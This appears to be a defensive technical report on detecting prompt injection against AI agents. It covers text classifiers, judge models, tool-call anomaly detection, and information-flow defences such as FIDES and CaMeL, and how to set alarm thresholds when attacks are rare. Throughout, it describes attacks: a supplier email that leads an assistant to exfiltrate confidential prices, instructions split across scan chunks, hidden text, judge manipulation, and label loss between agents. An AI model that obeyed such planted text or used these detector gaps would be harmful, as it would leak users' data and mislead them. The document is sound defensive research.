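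A detector's performance also depends on the languages in its training data. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, and the smaller version's AUROC fell from 0.995 in English to 0.942 across several languages. Probes may transfer better. Dong and colleagues trained one on English text, and it scored 0.975 on the English test and 0.940 on a Chinese version. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and two languages with abundant training data.

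A text classifier cannot score words in an image until other software extracts them. A probe on a model that reads images avoids that step but may learn to detect something other than hostile instructions. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe on an agent that works from screenshots separated visual injections from clean screens almost perfectly. It scored only 0.489 at separating the same injections from scrambled controls, which is no better than guessing.

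Conversely, a document can contain text that software can extract but a person cannot see. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for this. One looks for tiny or background-coloured text and asks a language model about any it finds. It took 1.35 seconds per résumé, and an estimated 86% of its alarms were correct. The other has a vision model compare the page images with the extracted text. It took 25 seconds, and 93% of its alarms were correct. Concealment is a useful clue because it doesn't depend on wording, but it would not help detect hostile instructions written visibly in an email.

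A detector can miss an instruction that is split between separately scanned pieces of text. Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces separately. If half of an instruction is in one piece and half in another, each may look harmless. Overlapping the pieces helps within a single document. To detect an instruction split across several documents, a detector has to scan them together, which takes longer and makes a short hostile passage easier to miss.

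### How hostile text can influence a judge

Hostile text can influence a judge model's verdict, just as it can influence a model that sorts alerts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that automatically searches for wording that steers a judge towards the attacker's preferred answer. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus acting as judges succeeded 25% to 46% of the time. Both models are old, and they were grading answers rather than looking for injections, so these rates do not apply directly to current injection detectors.

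Shi and colleagues report some contrary evidence. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time against an undefended agent running GPT-4.1, but the same model detected nearly all of them when it served as the judge. These attacks mostly addressed the agent. An attacker who knows about the judge can write text aimed at both, and the judge's ability to detect such text needs a separate test.

The judge should have no tools, and the software should treat a missing or malformed verdict as an alarm. These precautions are easy to add. A second judge based on a different model may catch some manipulation that the first misses, but the two could share the same weakness.

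### The supplier email under a classifier and a judge

A classifier like Prompt Guard 2 detects explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Email B contains no such attempt, so the classifier would probably give it a low score. The company could lower the threshold, but legitimate requests from suppliers would then trigger alarms too.

To classify email B correctly, the classifier would need to know that the sender is unknown, that the employee asked only for a summary, and that no data may leave the company, none of which is in the email. Adding this information to the input may not work. When Liu gave the user's request to Sheltron, a classifier whose documentation does not describe that use, its false positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. A classifier would have to be trained on requests, labels and limits before it could use them.

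A judge can use such information without training. Given the employee's request, it could identify finding and sending prices as outside the task of summarizing. But email B addresses the employee, as the EchoLeak email did, and Liu's judge prompt told the model not to flag ordinary requests between people. Because of that instruction, the judge might not flag email B. Without it, the judge might flag an account manager's request that the employee confirm a delivery date.

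The task limit and the provenance label would help the judge tell the two emails apart. In Email B, an unknown sender asks for confidential data to be sent to an address they supply, which the limit forbids, while the account manager is a known contact who wants a date. If the employee's request had been vague and the company had set no limit, even a capable judge would have to guess. A correct verdict would still show only that someone attempted an attack, because the judge reads the email before the assistant acts.

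### What a standard could specify for text detectors

The detector should scan text from every outside source before it enters the context window. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude agents, a probe scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs before the agent receives them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning to it. A standard should also require scans of tool descriptions, skills and messages from other agents, and of notes before the agent saves them.

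The detector should scan the whole of each text, words in images, text hidden from human readers, and linked documents that the agent opens. The company should list the languages it has tested. It also needs a rule for text that the detector fails to scan. About a quarter of the résumés in one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets lacked a valid result from at least one of their two detectors, mainly because the slower one timed out on long documents. The software could hold such text back or mark it as unscanned, but it should not silently treat it as harmless.

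For each scan, the trace should record the score or verdict, the threshold, the versions of the detector and any judge prompt, and what the software did next. For each alarm, it should also record the passage that triggered it and that passage's provenance label, if the detector can identify the passage.

A vendor or company that claims a detection rate should report with it:

- the false positive rate at that threshold, measured on harmless outputs from the agent's own tools, and the share of tasks that false alarms interrupted;
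- separate detection rates for each type of attack and each language, including attacks worded as ordinary business requests;
- results on harmless text with trigger words and on harmless instructions between people;
- any known overlap between the training and test data;
- the delay per check, with the length of text and the hardware.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on how rare attacks are. Detection rates on published attacks will overstate how well a detector performs against an attacker who adapts to it.

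Vendors should also report the text detector's results separately from those of other defences. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode and never with it. But auto mode both scans text and blocks dangerous actions, so readers cannot tell from these figures how many attacks the text scan alone would have stopped.

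## Detecting an attack from what the agent does

Email B may well get past a text detector, but the file search and web fetch that follow are harder to disguise. A detector that works from the trace can examine those steps regardless of how the attacker worded the email. It can compare the run with normal runs, compare each call with the user's request, or track which texts influenced each call.

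### Modelling normal sequences of tool calls

A sequence model applies anomaly detection to tool calls instead of network traffic. In the simplest version, software counts how often each call follows another in harmless traces. Suppose the assistant has handled 1,000 requests for mail summaries, all of which began with a mail search. In 40 of them it then searched the files, and in five of those 40 it went on to fetch a web address. The estimated probability of the supplier attack's sequence is

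*P* = (40/1,000) × (5/40) = 0.005

Only one summary in 200 would follow this path, so the software could flag it. But if the company builds a single profile for all the assistant's work, the sequence looks much less unusual, because an employee researching a supplier often needs mail, a file and a web page. The company therefore needs a separate profile for each kind of task, and something must first classify each request.

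*TraceAegis* (2025) uses each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a company can record at a gateway. It needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. According to Zavrak, it checks new traces against learned templates and reports an F1 score above 0.94, but it needs labelled templates for each scenario. The method therefore suits an agent that processes refunds better than an assistant that does whatever employees ask.

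### Iyer's test on unfamiliar attacks

A detector is more useful if it also recognises kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (Iyer, 2026) tested for this ability on 2,500 synthetic traces, 500 for each of five simulated organisations. Half the traces were attacks, from five families: prompt injection, tool hijacking (redirecting the agent's operations to the attacker), data exfiltration, social engineering, and uncategorised attacks labelled "unknown". Iyer left each family out of the training data in turn and tested the detector on it.

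The experiment compared two ways of encoding a trace. The conversational code had 26 tokens for features such as the type of tool, an external recipient or a phrase typical of injections. The structural code had nine: system instruction, user message, assistant response, tool call, arguments, tool result, final output, error and other. The structural code recorded that the agent called a tool, but not which tool or with what arguments. A small neural network read the tokens of each code in order and produced a suspicion score. A third detector combined both codes and learned how much weight to give each.

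Iyer measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), also called AUROC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold changes. An area below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate harmless traces as more suspicious than attacks.

| Family left out of training | Conversational code | Structural code | Both codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hijacking | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
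| Data exfiltration | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Unknown | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Social engineering | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| None (all families in training) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The structural code did much better on tool hijacking and data exfiltration but worse on social engineering, where the signs of an attack are mostly in the wording. Pooling the organisations' training changed the results by no more than 0.02. Iyer concludes that agent security is "fundamentally a structural problem", because attackers who reword a message still cannot hide what the agent does.

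### What the nine-token code can distinguish

The supplier attack is coded as a user message, three rounds (each with a response, call, arguments and result), and then the answer. Suppose another employee asks the assistant to compare the supplier's latest offer with the price agreement and the list price on the supplier's website. The assistant searches the mail, searches the files, fetches a web page and answers. Both runs have the same code, so a detector that reads only the code must give them the same score.

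This puts a limit on the AUC. Let *s* be the probability that a random attack and a random harmless trace have the same code. Each such pair is a tie, which counts as half, so

AUC ≤ 1 − *s*/2

An AUC of 0.85 is possible only if *s* is at most 30%, and an AUC of 0.97 only if *s* is at most 6%. So most of Iyer's attacks must have differed in shape from most of the harmless traces. The supplier example shows that real attacks may not differ in this way.

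The published algorithm never produces two of its nine tokens, "error" and "other", and it adds the "arguments" token after every tool call, so that token carries no extra information. The output therefore records little more than the order of the turns and the number of calls.

The way Iyer generated the traces could explain the high scores. Iyer used a program to generate them, mirroring documented attacks with placeholder content. If the program tended to give attacks an extra tool call, the network could have learned to count calls. Leaving out one family would not remove this cue if the other families shared it. The cue might also explain why the network scored highest on the unknown attacks, which should be hard to detect. Iyer does not report how many calls the harmless and hostile traces contained, or how well counting calls alone would have detected the attacks. Kale and Vishwanath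 found similar cues in AgentDojo.

The 0.26 for the conversational code is also suspicious. In that test, the network gave harmless traces an average attack probability of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for the attacks. Iyer says this happened because the network had learned to treat unfamiliar traces as dangerous. But harmless traces made up at least half of its training data, so they should have been familiar. Something else probably went wrong, which makes the 71-point improvement on unknown attacks hard to interpret.

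On recorded agent sessions, Zavrak's metadata classifiers scored only 0.64, even though they had the tool names that Iyer's code drops. When the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, the score rose to 0.898, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognise tasks. Iyer held out attack families but does not mention holding out tasks.

Iyer lists synthetic data as a limitation and calls real-world validation critical. The experiment also included no adaptive attackers, who could split up tool calls, add harmless ones or imitate a normal run. It shows that the shape of a run can separate these synthetic attacks from these harmless traces, but it is weak evidence that the nine-token code would work in a company.

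A better code would keep more of the trace. Iyer suggests adding the access scope and sensitivity of each call. If the code also included the destination, the supplier attack would become "outside mail, confidential file, company data to a new outside address". The harmless comparison would end with "public page, no company data sent". An evaluator could test the code by pairing each attack with a harmless run that has the same number and order of calls.

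Even a detector that reads the content can miss a small change. One of Zavrak's classifiers detected 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's arguments and its output, but only 37% of the 57 that altered the arguments alone. If an assistant sends a routine email to the wrong person, its sequence of actions is normal, so a detector can notice the mistake only if it knows who the user meant to email.

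### Comparing each action with the user's request

Task Shield, a defence from 2025, checks every proposed tool call against the user's task before the call runs. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes it as blocking calls that do not contribute to the task. In the supplier attack, the mail search clearly contributes to a summary. The file search is debatable, since the price agreement might help explain an email. The web fetch does not contribute, because summarising mail does not require sending prices to a stranger.

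*AgentTracer* (2026) makes this judgement by breaking the request into steps, working out an authorised scope for each, and comparing every call with the scope's action, target and constraints. For the employee's request, the authorised action is reading and summarising mail, and the target is mail about the supplier. If the constraints include the company's limit on sending data outside, the web fetch fails all three checks.

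Users often leave details out of their requests. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file has specified the action but not the amount or the payee. *AgentTracer* lets a source the user has authorised supply these details, but doesn't let it extend the agent's authority. The bill could set the amount, for example, but not add a password change. If the bill is fraudulent, the payment still matches the request, so comparing the two gives no warning.

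*AttriGuard* (2026) uses a model to compare the main agent's proposed call with the calls that a second agent, called a shadow agent, made for the same task. The model allows the proposed call if it is similar to the shadow agent's calls. Its instructions define anything the shadow agent did as safe, even if it seems to make little sense for the task. This should reduce false alarms about unusual but legitimate steps. However, if the hostile text also leads the shadow agent to make a similar call, the model will approve the attack.

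What a judging model catches depends heavily on exactly what it is asked. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a defence against poisoned tool descriptions, tells its judge to reject a tool only if it is "completely unrelated to the task" and to ignore the parameters. That may be reasonable for screening descriptions. In the supplier attack, however, the judge would probably approve the web fetch, because looking something up could help with a summary and the stolen prices are in the parameters it ignores. A standard that requires an "alignment check" should therefore specify that the check covers argument values.

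One advantage of a judge that compares actions with requests, over one that looks for injections, is that it does not have to read email B. It needs only the request, the task limits and the proposed call. Some of the attacker's words could still reach it in the call's arguments, such as the body of an outgoing message.

The method depends on a clear request from the user. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request left for outside content to decide. On an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action itself open, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two categories with more precise requests.

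Progent and DRIFT, which derive a set of permitted actions from the request, kept attack success at or below 11% in every category. But for many of the open-ended tasks, they permitted only tools that read data, so the agent could not have finished the job. With DRIFT, the share of harmless tasks that an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent reduced completion of harmless tasks by at most seven percentage points. Whichever method a company uses, the trace should record the scope the software derived from the request, so that an auditor can tell whether an error came from misinterpreting the request or from comparing the agent's actions with that scope incorrectly.

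### Tracking information flow with FIDES

The third method tracks which data influenced a call, without judging whether the call looks sensible. It adapts information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version for agents.

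FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. Trusted text mixed with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

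Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call or its arguments.
- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the data.

In the supplier attack, email B is untrusted, and only certain employees may read the price agreement. Once the model has read email B, everything it generates is untrusted too, so the web fetch breaks the first rule. The fetch also breaks the second rule, because the attacker is not authorised to read the agreement. The check does not depend on how persuasive the email was.

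Applied this simply, the first rule would also block much legitimate work. If the employee asked the assistant to summarise the mail and send the summary to her manager, the assistant would have to read untrusted mail before sending anything. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model, which chooses the tool calls, receives only the variable's name. It can have a separate model with no tools summarise the contents, store the summary in another variable, and send that summary to the manager without reading it. The policy then has to allow an untrusted message body, but still require that the decision to send it and the choice of recipient be trusted.

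Sometimes the planning model needs to learn something from the mail, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker can influence only one bit. But if the agent then copies the time and guest list from the email into a calendar invitation, an outsider chooses who receives it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. Adding the same labels and checks to the ordinary agent also reduced the number of successful attacks to zero. The policy checks therefore provided the security, and the variables mainly let the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed.

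| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary agent, o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| FIDES with policy checks, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked these by design, much as it would block an agent asked to install a program by following a README. A company could let such calls run and only record an alarm, but the second row suggests that an ordinary agent would then set off alarms on more than half of harmless banking tasks.

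The count of zero successful attacks needs some qualification. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they chose the labels knowing where the attacks would appear. They also left out of the count some injected actions that the policy permitted, such as creating a calendar event with no guests or posting a message that everyone in the channel was allowed to read. Under the definition proposed earlier, an unrequested message or event would still be a hijacking.

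A company would have to assign the labels without knowing where attacks will appear. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that the system will label hostile text as trusted if someone tricks a user into pasting it. They also report that a missing label in FIDES defaults to trusted. A standard should require missing labels to default to untrusted.

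### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. A privileged model reads only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A quarantined model processes the outside data but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks the security policy at each tool call.

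For the employee's request, the program would search the mail, pass the results to the quarantined model and return the summary. It would contain no file search or web fetch, and email B could not add one. The attack would fail, but it would leave no unusual call to detect, so the company would still need a text detector to learn that someone had tried.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, while using about 2.8 times as many tokens. Other tests found a greater loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in harmless tasks completed on four of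 five models.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a text detector, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 cases, so the two defenses may differ by only two successful attacks.

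Part of the drop in task completion may come from poor tool documentation. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks to get reasonable results. The drop is also smaller for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

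Their main finding is that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator passed the resulting summary to a third agent as part of a request. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking text as untrusted was lost when the text passed between them.

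Multi-CaMeL, the successor to CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests did not include security policies on the data itself, so the results show that attackers could not add actions but leave open whether they could corrupt the values in permitted actions.

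Other successors focus on those values. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced completion of harmless tasks by at most seven percentage points, although Ma also led the development of ROPE. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two more successors. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted influence through both the model and the surrounding software, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive arguments. These methods are closer to what a detection standard needs because they can link an alarm to a particular value and its source.

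Information-flow tracking works less well when one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that run shell commands and found no measurable security gain on five models, though the result applies only to that adaptation. Mouse clicks pose the same problem because their effect depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan with many branches for possible screens. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but an attacker could still choose which branch the agent followed. For example, if the plan included closing any cookie notice, an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click on it.

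Labels can also miss information that the agent reveals through its choices. Suppose the employee tells the assistant to accept a supplier's meeting invitation only if the agreed price is above €50. The supplier learns something about the price from the acceptance, even though it contains no confidential text. Costa and colleagues exclude such indirect leaks from FIDES's guarantee because blocking them all would prevent too much useful work.

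### Attacks that leave no odd behaviour

Some attacks change only what the agent tells its user. Suppose email B contains a false claim that the price agreement has expired and an instruction to leave other suppliers' offers out of any summary. The assistant searches the mail once and writes a misleading answer. The sequence of calls is normal, every call matches the employee's request, and no confidential data leaves the company. All three methods would probably treat the run as harmless, even if the employee then signs a worse contract.

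FIDES and CaMeL keep hostile text away from the planning model, but a quarantined model still has to read it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make that model return an empty summary. One AgentDojo attack gets a travel assistant to praise a particular destination. Costa and colleagues do not count this as a successful injection because it changes neither the agent's actions nor who can read confidential data. A policy that allowed only trusted text in answers would stop the attack, but an assistant under that policy could not summarise outside mail.

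A false summary also falls outside the definition of a hijacking proposed earlier, as long as the agent takes no unauthorised action. A standard should state this, or buyers may assume that a high detection rate covers false summaries. It could still limit the damage by requiring the assistant to show the source of each claim in its answer. The software could also have the quarantined model summarise each email separately, so that email B could not make it omit another supplier's offer. The false claim about the price agreement would remain, but the employee would see that it came from an unknown sender.

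## Setting alarm thresholds when attacks are rare

Text detectors and action checks both raise false alarms. How much those alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of checked texts or actions that are attacks. When attacks are very rare, nearly all alarms are false, even from a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags only 1% of harmless texts.

### The share of alarms that are real

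Network security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

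The same sum works for a detector. If π is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then true alarms make up π*d* of all texts and false alarms make up (1 − π)*f*. The share of alarms that are real is

*P* = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies this to a company whose agents read a million texts a day and whose detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts.

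| Hostile texts | Attacks a day | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because almost all the texts in every row are harmless. In the last row, detecting every attack would add only half a true alarm a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 9.5 in 999,990, or about 1 in 105,000.

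Axelsson reached a similar figure for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged every intrusion record, its false positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The best detectors he reviewed came close to this rate, but several had rates ten to a thousand times too high. He assumed the number of intrusions because he had little data on real ones.

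### How common the attacks are

The best public count of prompt injections covers the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Many of these instructions, such as notices telling AI crawlers to leave a site's content alone, would not count as attacks under the definition proposed earlier. Few would have worked, either. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, compliance reached at most 8%, and only for smaller models reading plain text. Pages that could hijack a good agent are therefore probably much rarer than one in 100,000, although the search must have missed some.

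Three companies have published their own figures:

- Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for typical injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the matches, and had people review the results. Most matches from simple searches were harmless, including many research papers and articles about prompt injection. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many pages that was.
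- Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases and sorts the injections in the company's data by purpose. For example, 28.6% tried to make an AI system produce irrelevant output and 14.2% tried to destroy data. These are shares of the injections found, so they can't provide a base rate.
- Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counted alarms from the company's own detector. Alarms on long prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts observed.

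Check Point's figure looks most like a base rate, but it counts alarms, not confirmed attacks. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 1% of prompts even if nobody attacked. Attacks may have increased, but Check Point Research also observed that prompts increasingly included large blocks of web pages and documents. If the detector makes more mistakes on that kind of text, false alarms would have risen too.

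Palo Alto Networks and Check Point sell products that detect these attacks, and Google sells security products and AI models. All three have access to data that outsiders lack, and they benefit commercially if customers worry about the threat.

None of these counts covers company email, the route in the supplier attack. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection in May. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools, priced from about $150 a month, for creating hostile emails and PDFs, but had not established that anyone was using such attacks widely. Proofpoint called the methods "still experimental". Both companies sell email security and would benefit from reporting more attacks, which makes their caution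 more believable.

A standard therefore can't assume a single base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with the same problem in deepfake detection, recommends reporting the share of alarms that are real across a plausible range of base rates, and stating the assumed rate and the uncertainty. For an email assistant, a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million seems reasonable until someone publishes better data.

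A company can narrow the range by dividing the number of attacks its analysts confirm by the detection rate. If they confirm 19 attacks among two million texts and the detector catches 95% of attacks, there were probably about 20, or 1 in 100,000. The detector will probably do worse on real attacks than it did in testing, which would make this estimate too low.

### Texts, tool calls and tasks

A false positive rate also means little without its unit. Axelsson grouped his million daily log records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms a day if it applied to records, but one if it applied to events.

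For agents, the unit could be a text, a tool call or a whole task. Liu measured false alarms per tool output and per task on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. The classifier ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of tool outputs, which interrupted 12.4% of tasks. Its successor flagged 30.1% of outputs and interrupted 69.1% of tasks.

If false alarms are independent and each task involves *n* texts, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

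1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Liu's tasks had about 3.5 outputs each, for which the formula gives 12% and 71%, close to the measured shares. Longer tasks are interrupted more often. If the company's million texts belong to 20,000 tasks with 50 texts each, a false positive rate of 1% per text would interrupt about 40% of tasks. To interrupt only 1% of tasks, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 5,000 texts.

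A vendor could therefore make the same detector look much better by reporting its false positives per text. A standard should require false positive rates per text for text detectors and per tool call for action checks. It should also require vendors to report the share of harmless tasks that each kind interrupts, so that buyers can compare the two.

### Fixing a false positive rate and checking it

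A standard should require the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, because a detector can have a high overall score and still flag many harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They chose these prompts to provoke false positives, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

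The standard should not specify the threshold itself. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, each time choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 score. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a rule such as "flag everything above 0.5" would mean something different after each retraining.

Showing that a detector has a very low false positive rate takes a very large test. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless texts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. In Liu's test, the classifier Horizon-Labs raised none on 339 AgentDojo outputs. That is a good result, but the true rate could still be almost 0.9%, which would mean 9,000 false alarms a day in the example. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 105,000 would take about 315,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm.

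Public benchmarks for agents are far too small for this, but the company's agents read that many texts in about eight hours. Nobody has to label them all, because when attacks are this rare, the share of all texts that the detector flags is close to an upper limit on its false positive rate. The company can choose a threshold using one week's traffic, check it on the next week's, and then measure the detection rate at that threshold with planted attacks.

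Vendors could report the share of attacks they detect at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per text, along with the number of harmless texts they tested. A 1% rate may be acceptable when an alarm only triggers another automatic check. If every alarm goes to a person, even a 0.01% rate means 100 false alarms a day when the system checks a million harmless texts daily.

### Analysts' time

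If an analyst needs six minutes to check an alarm, the 10,000 false alarms in the example would take 1,000 hours, or a full day's work for 125 people. At that pace, one analyst can check 80 alarms a day, so a company with one analyst needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 14,000. About 12% of the alarms would then be real, if the detector still caught 95% of attacks at the stricter setting.

The analyst might not keep taking those alarms seriously. Axelsson assumed a security officer could cope if half the alarms were false, and thought even this was optimistic. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting the system by that point. He knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection. A standard could require companies to record how many alarms analysts closed without opening the trace, which would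 give an early sign that they had stopped paying attention.

Not every alarm needs an immediate response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Similarly, when an email raises an alarm, the software could monitor the task more closely and alert an analyst only if a later tool call also looked suspicious.

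### Stricter thresholds for harmful actions

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth checking if the possible harm is large enough. If a check costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *H*, it is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above *C*/*H*. A €5 check before a €50,000 payment is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000. If the assistant is instead about to save a draft that would cost €50 to correct, the chance would have to be above 1 in 10. In the last row of the table, about one alarm in 1,050 is real, so an alarm would justify checking the payment but not the draft.

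For this reason, a standard should require a company to group its agents' tools by how much harm they could cause and set a separate threshold for each group. The software should stop a payment at a lower suspicion score than it would stop a calendar search.

Checking only actions that could do harm also raises the base rate. Suppose the agents make 5,000 tool calls a day that pay money or send data outside the company, and five of the day's ten attacks lead to such a call. One call in 1,000 is then hostile. A detector with the same 95% and 1% rates would raise about five true alarms and 50 false ones, which one analyst could handle. This check misses attempts that the agent ignored, but the company can still log text alarms for these and review them in batches.

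### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Suppose it also has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and it examines only the texts that the first detector flagged. In the last row of the table, it would confirm about nine of the 9.5 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from under 0.1% to 8.3%, while the combined detection rate would fall to about 90%. A third independent check with the same rates would leave about one false alarm a day and raise the share of real alarms to about 90%.

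These calculations are wrong if both detectors make mistakes on the same texts. The table shows the effect of these shared mistakes, assuming the second detector still confirms 95% of the true alarms.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% |

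Two text detectors are rarely independent, because they read the same words and their developers often use similar models and training data. They can even be the same detector under two names, as with InjecGuard and PIGuard, which Liu found gave identical scores on every input. Different models can share a weakness too. Shire and Kim trained three types of detector on the same data, and even at the most favourable thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, all three wrongly flagged 23% to 28% of the harmless security-related prompts. Detectors can also miss the same attacks, which a second check on the first detector's alarms can't recover.

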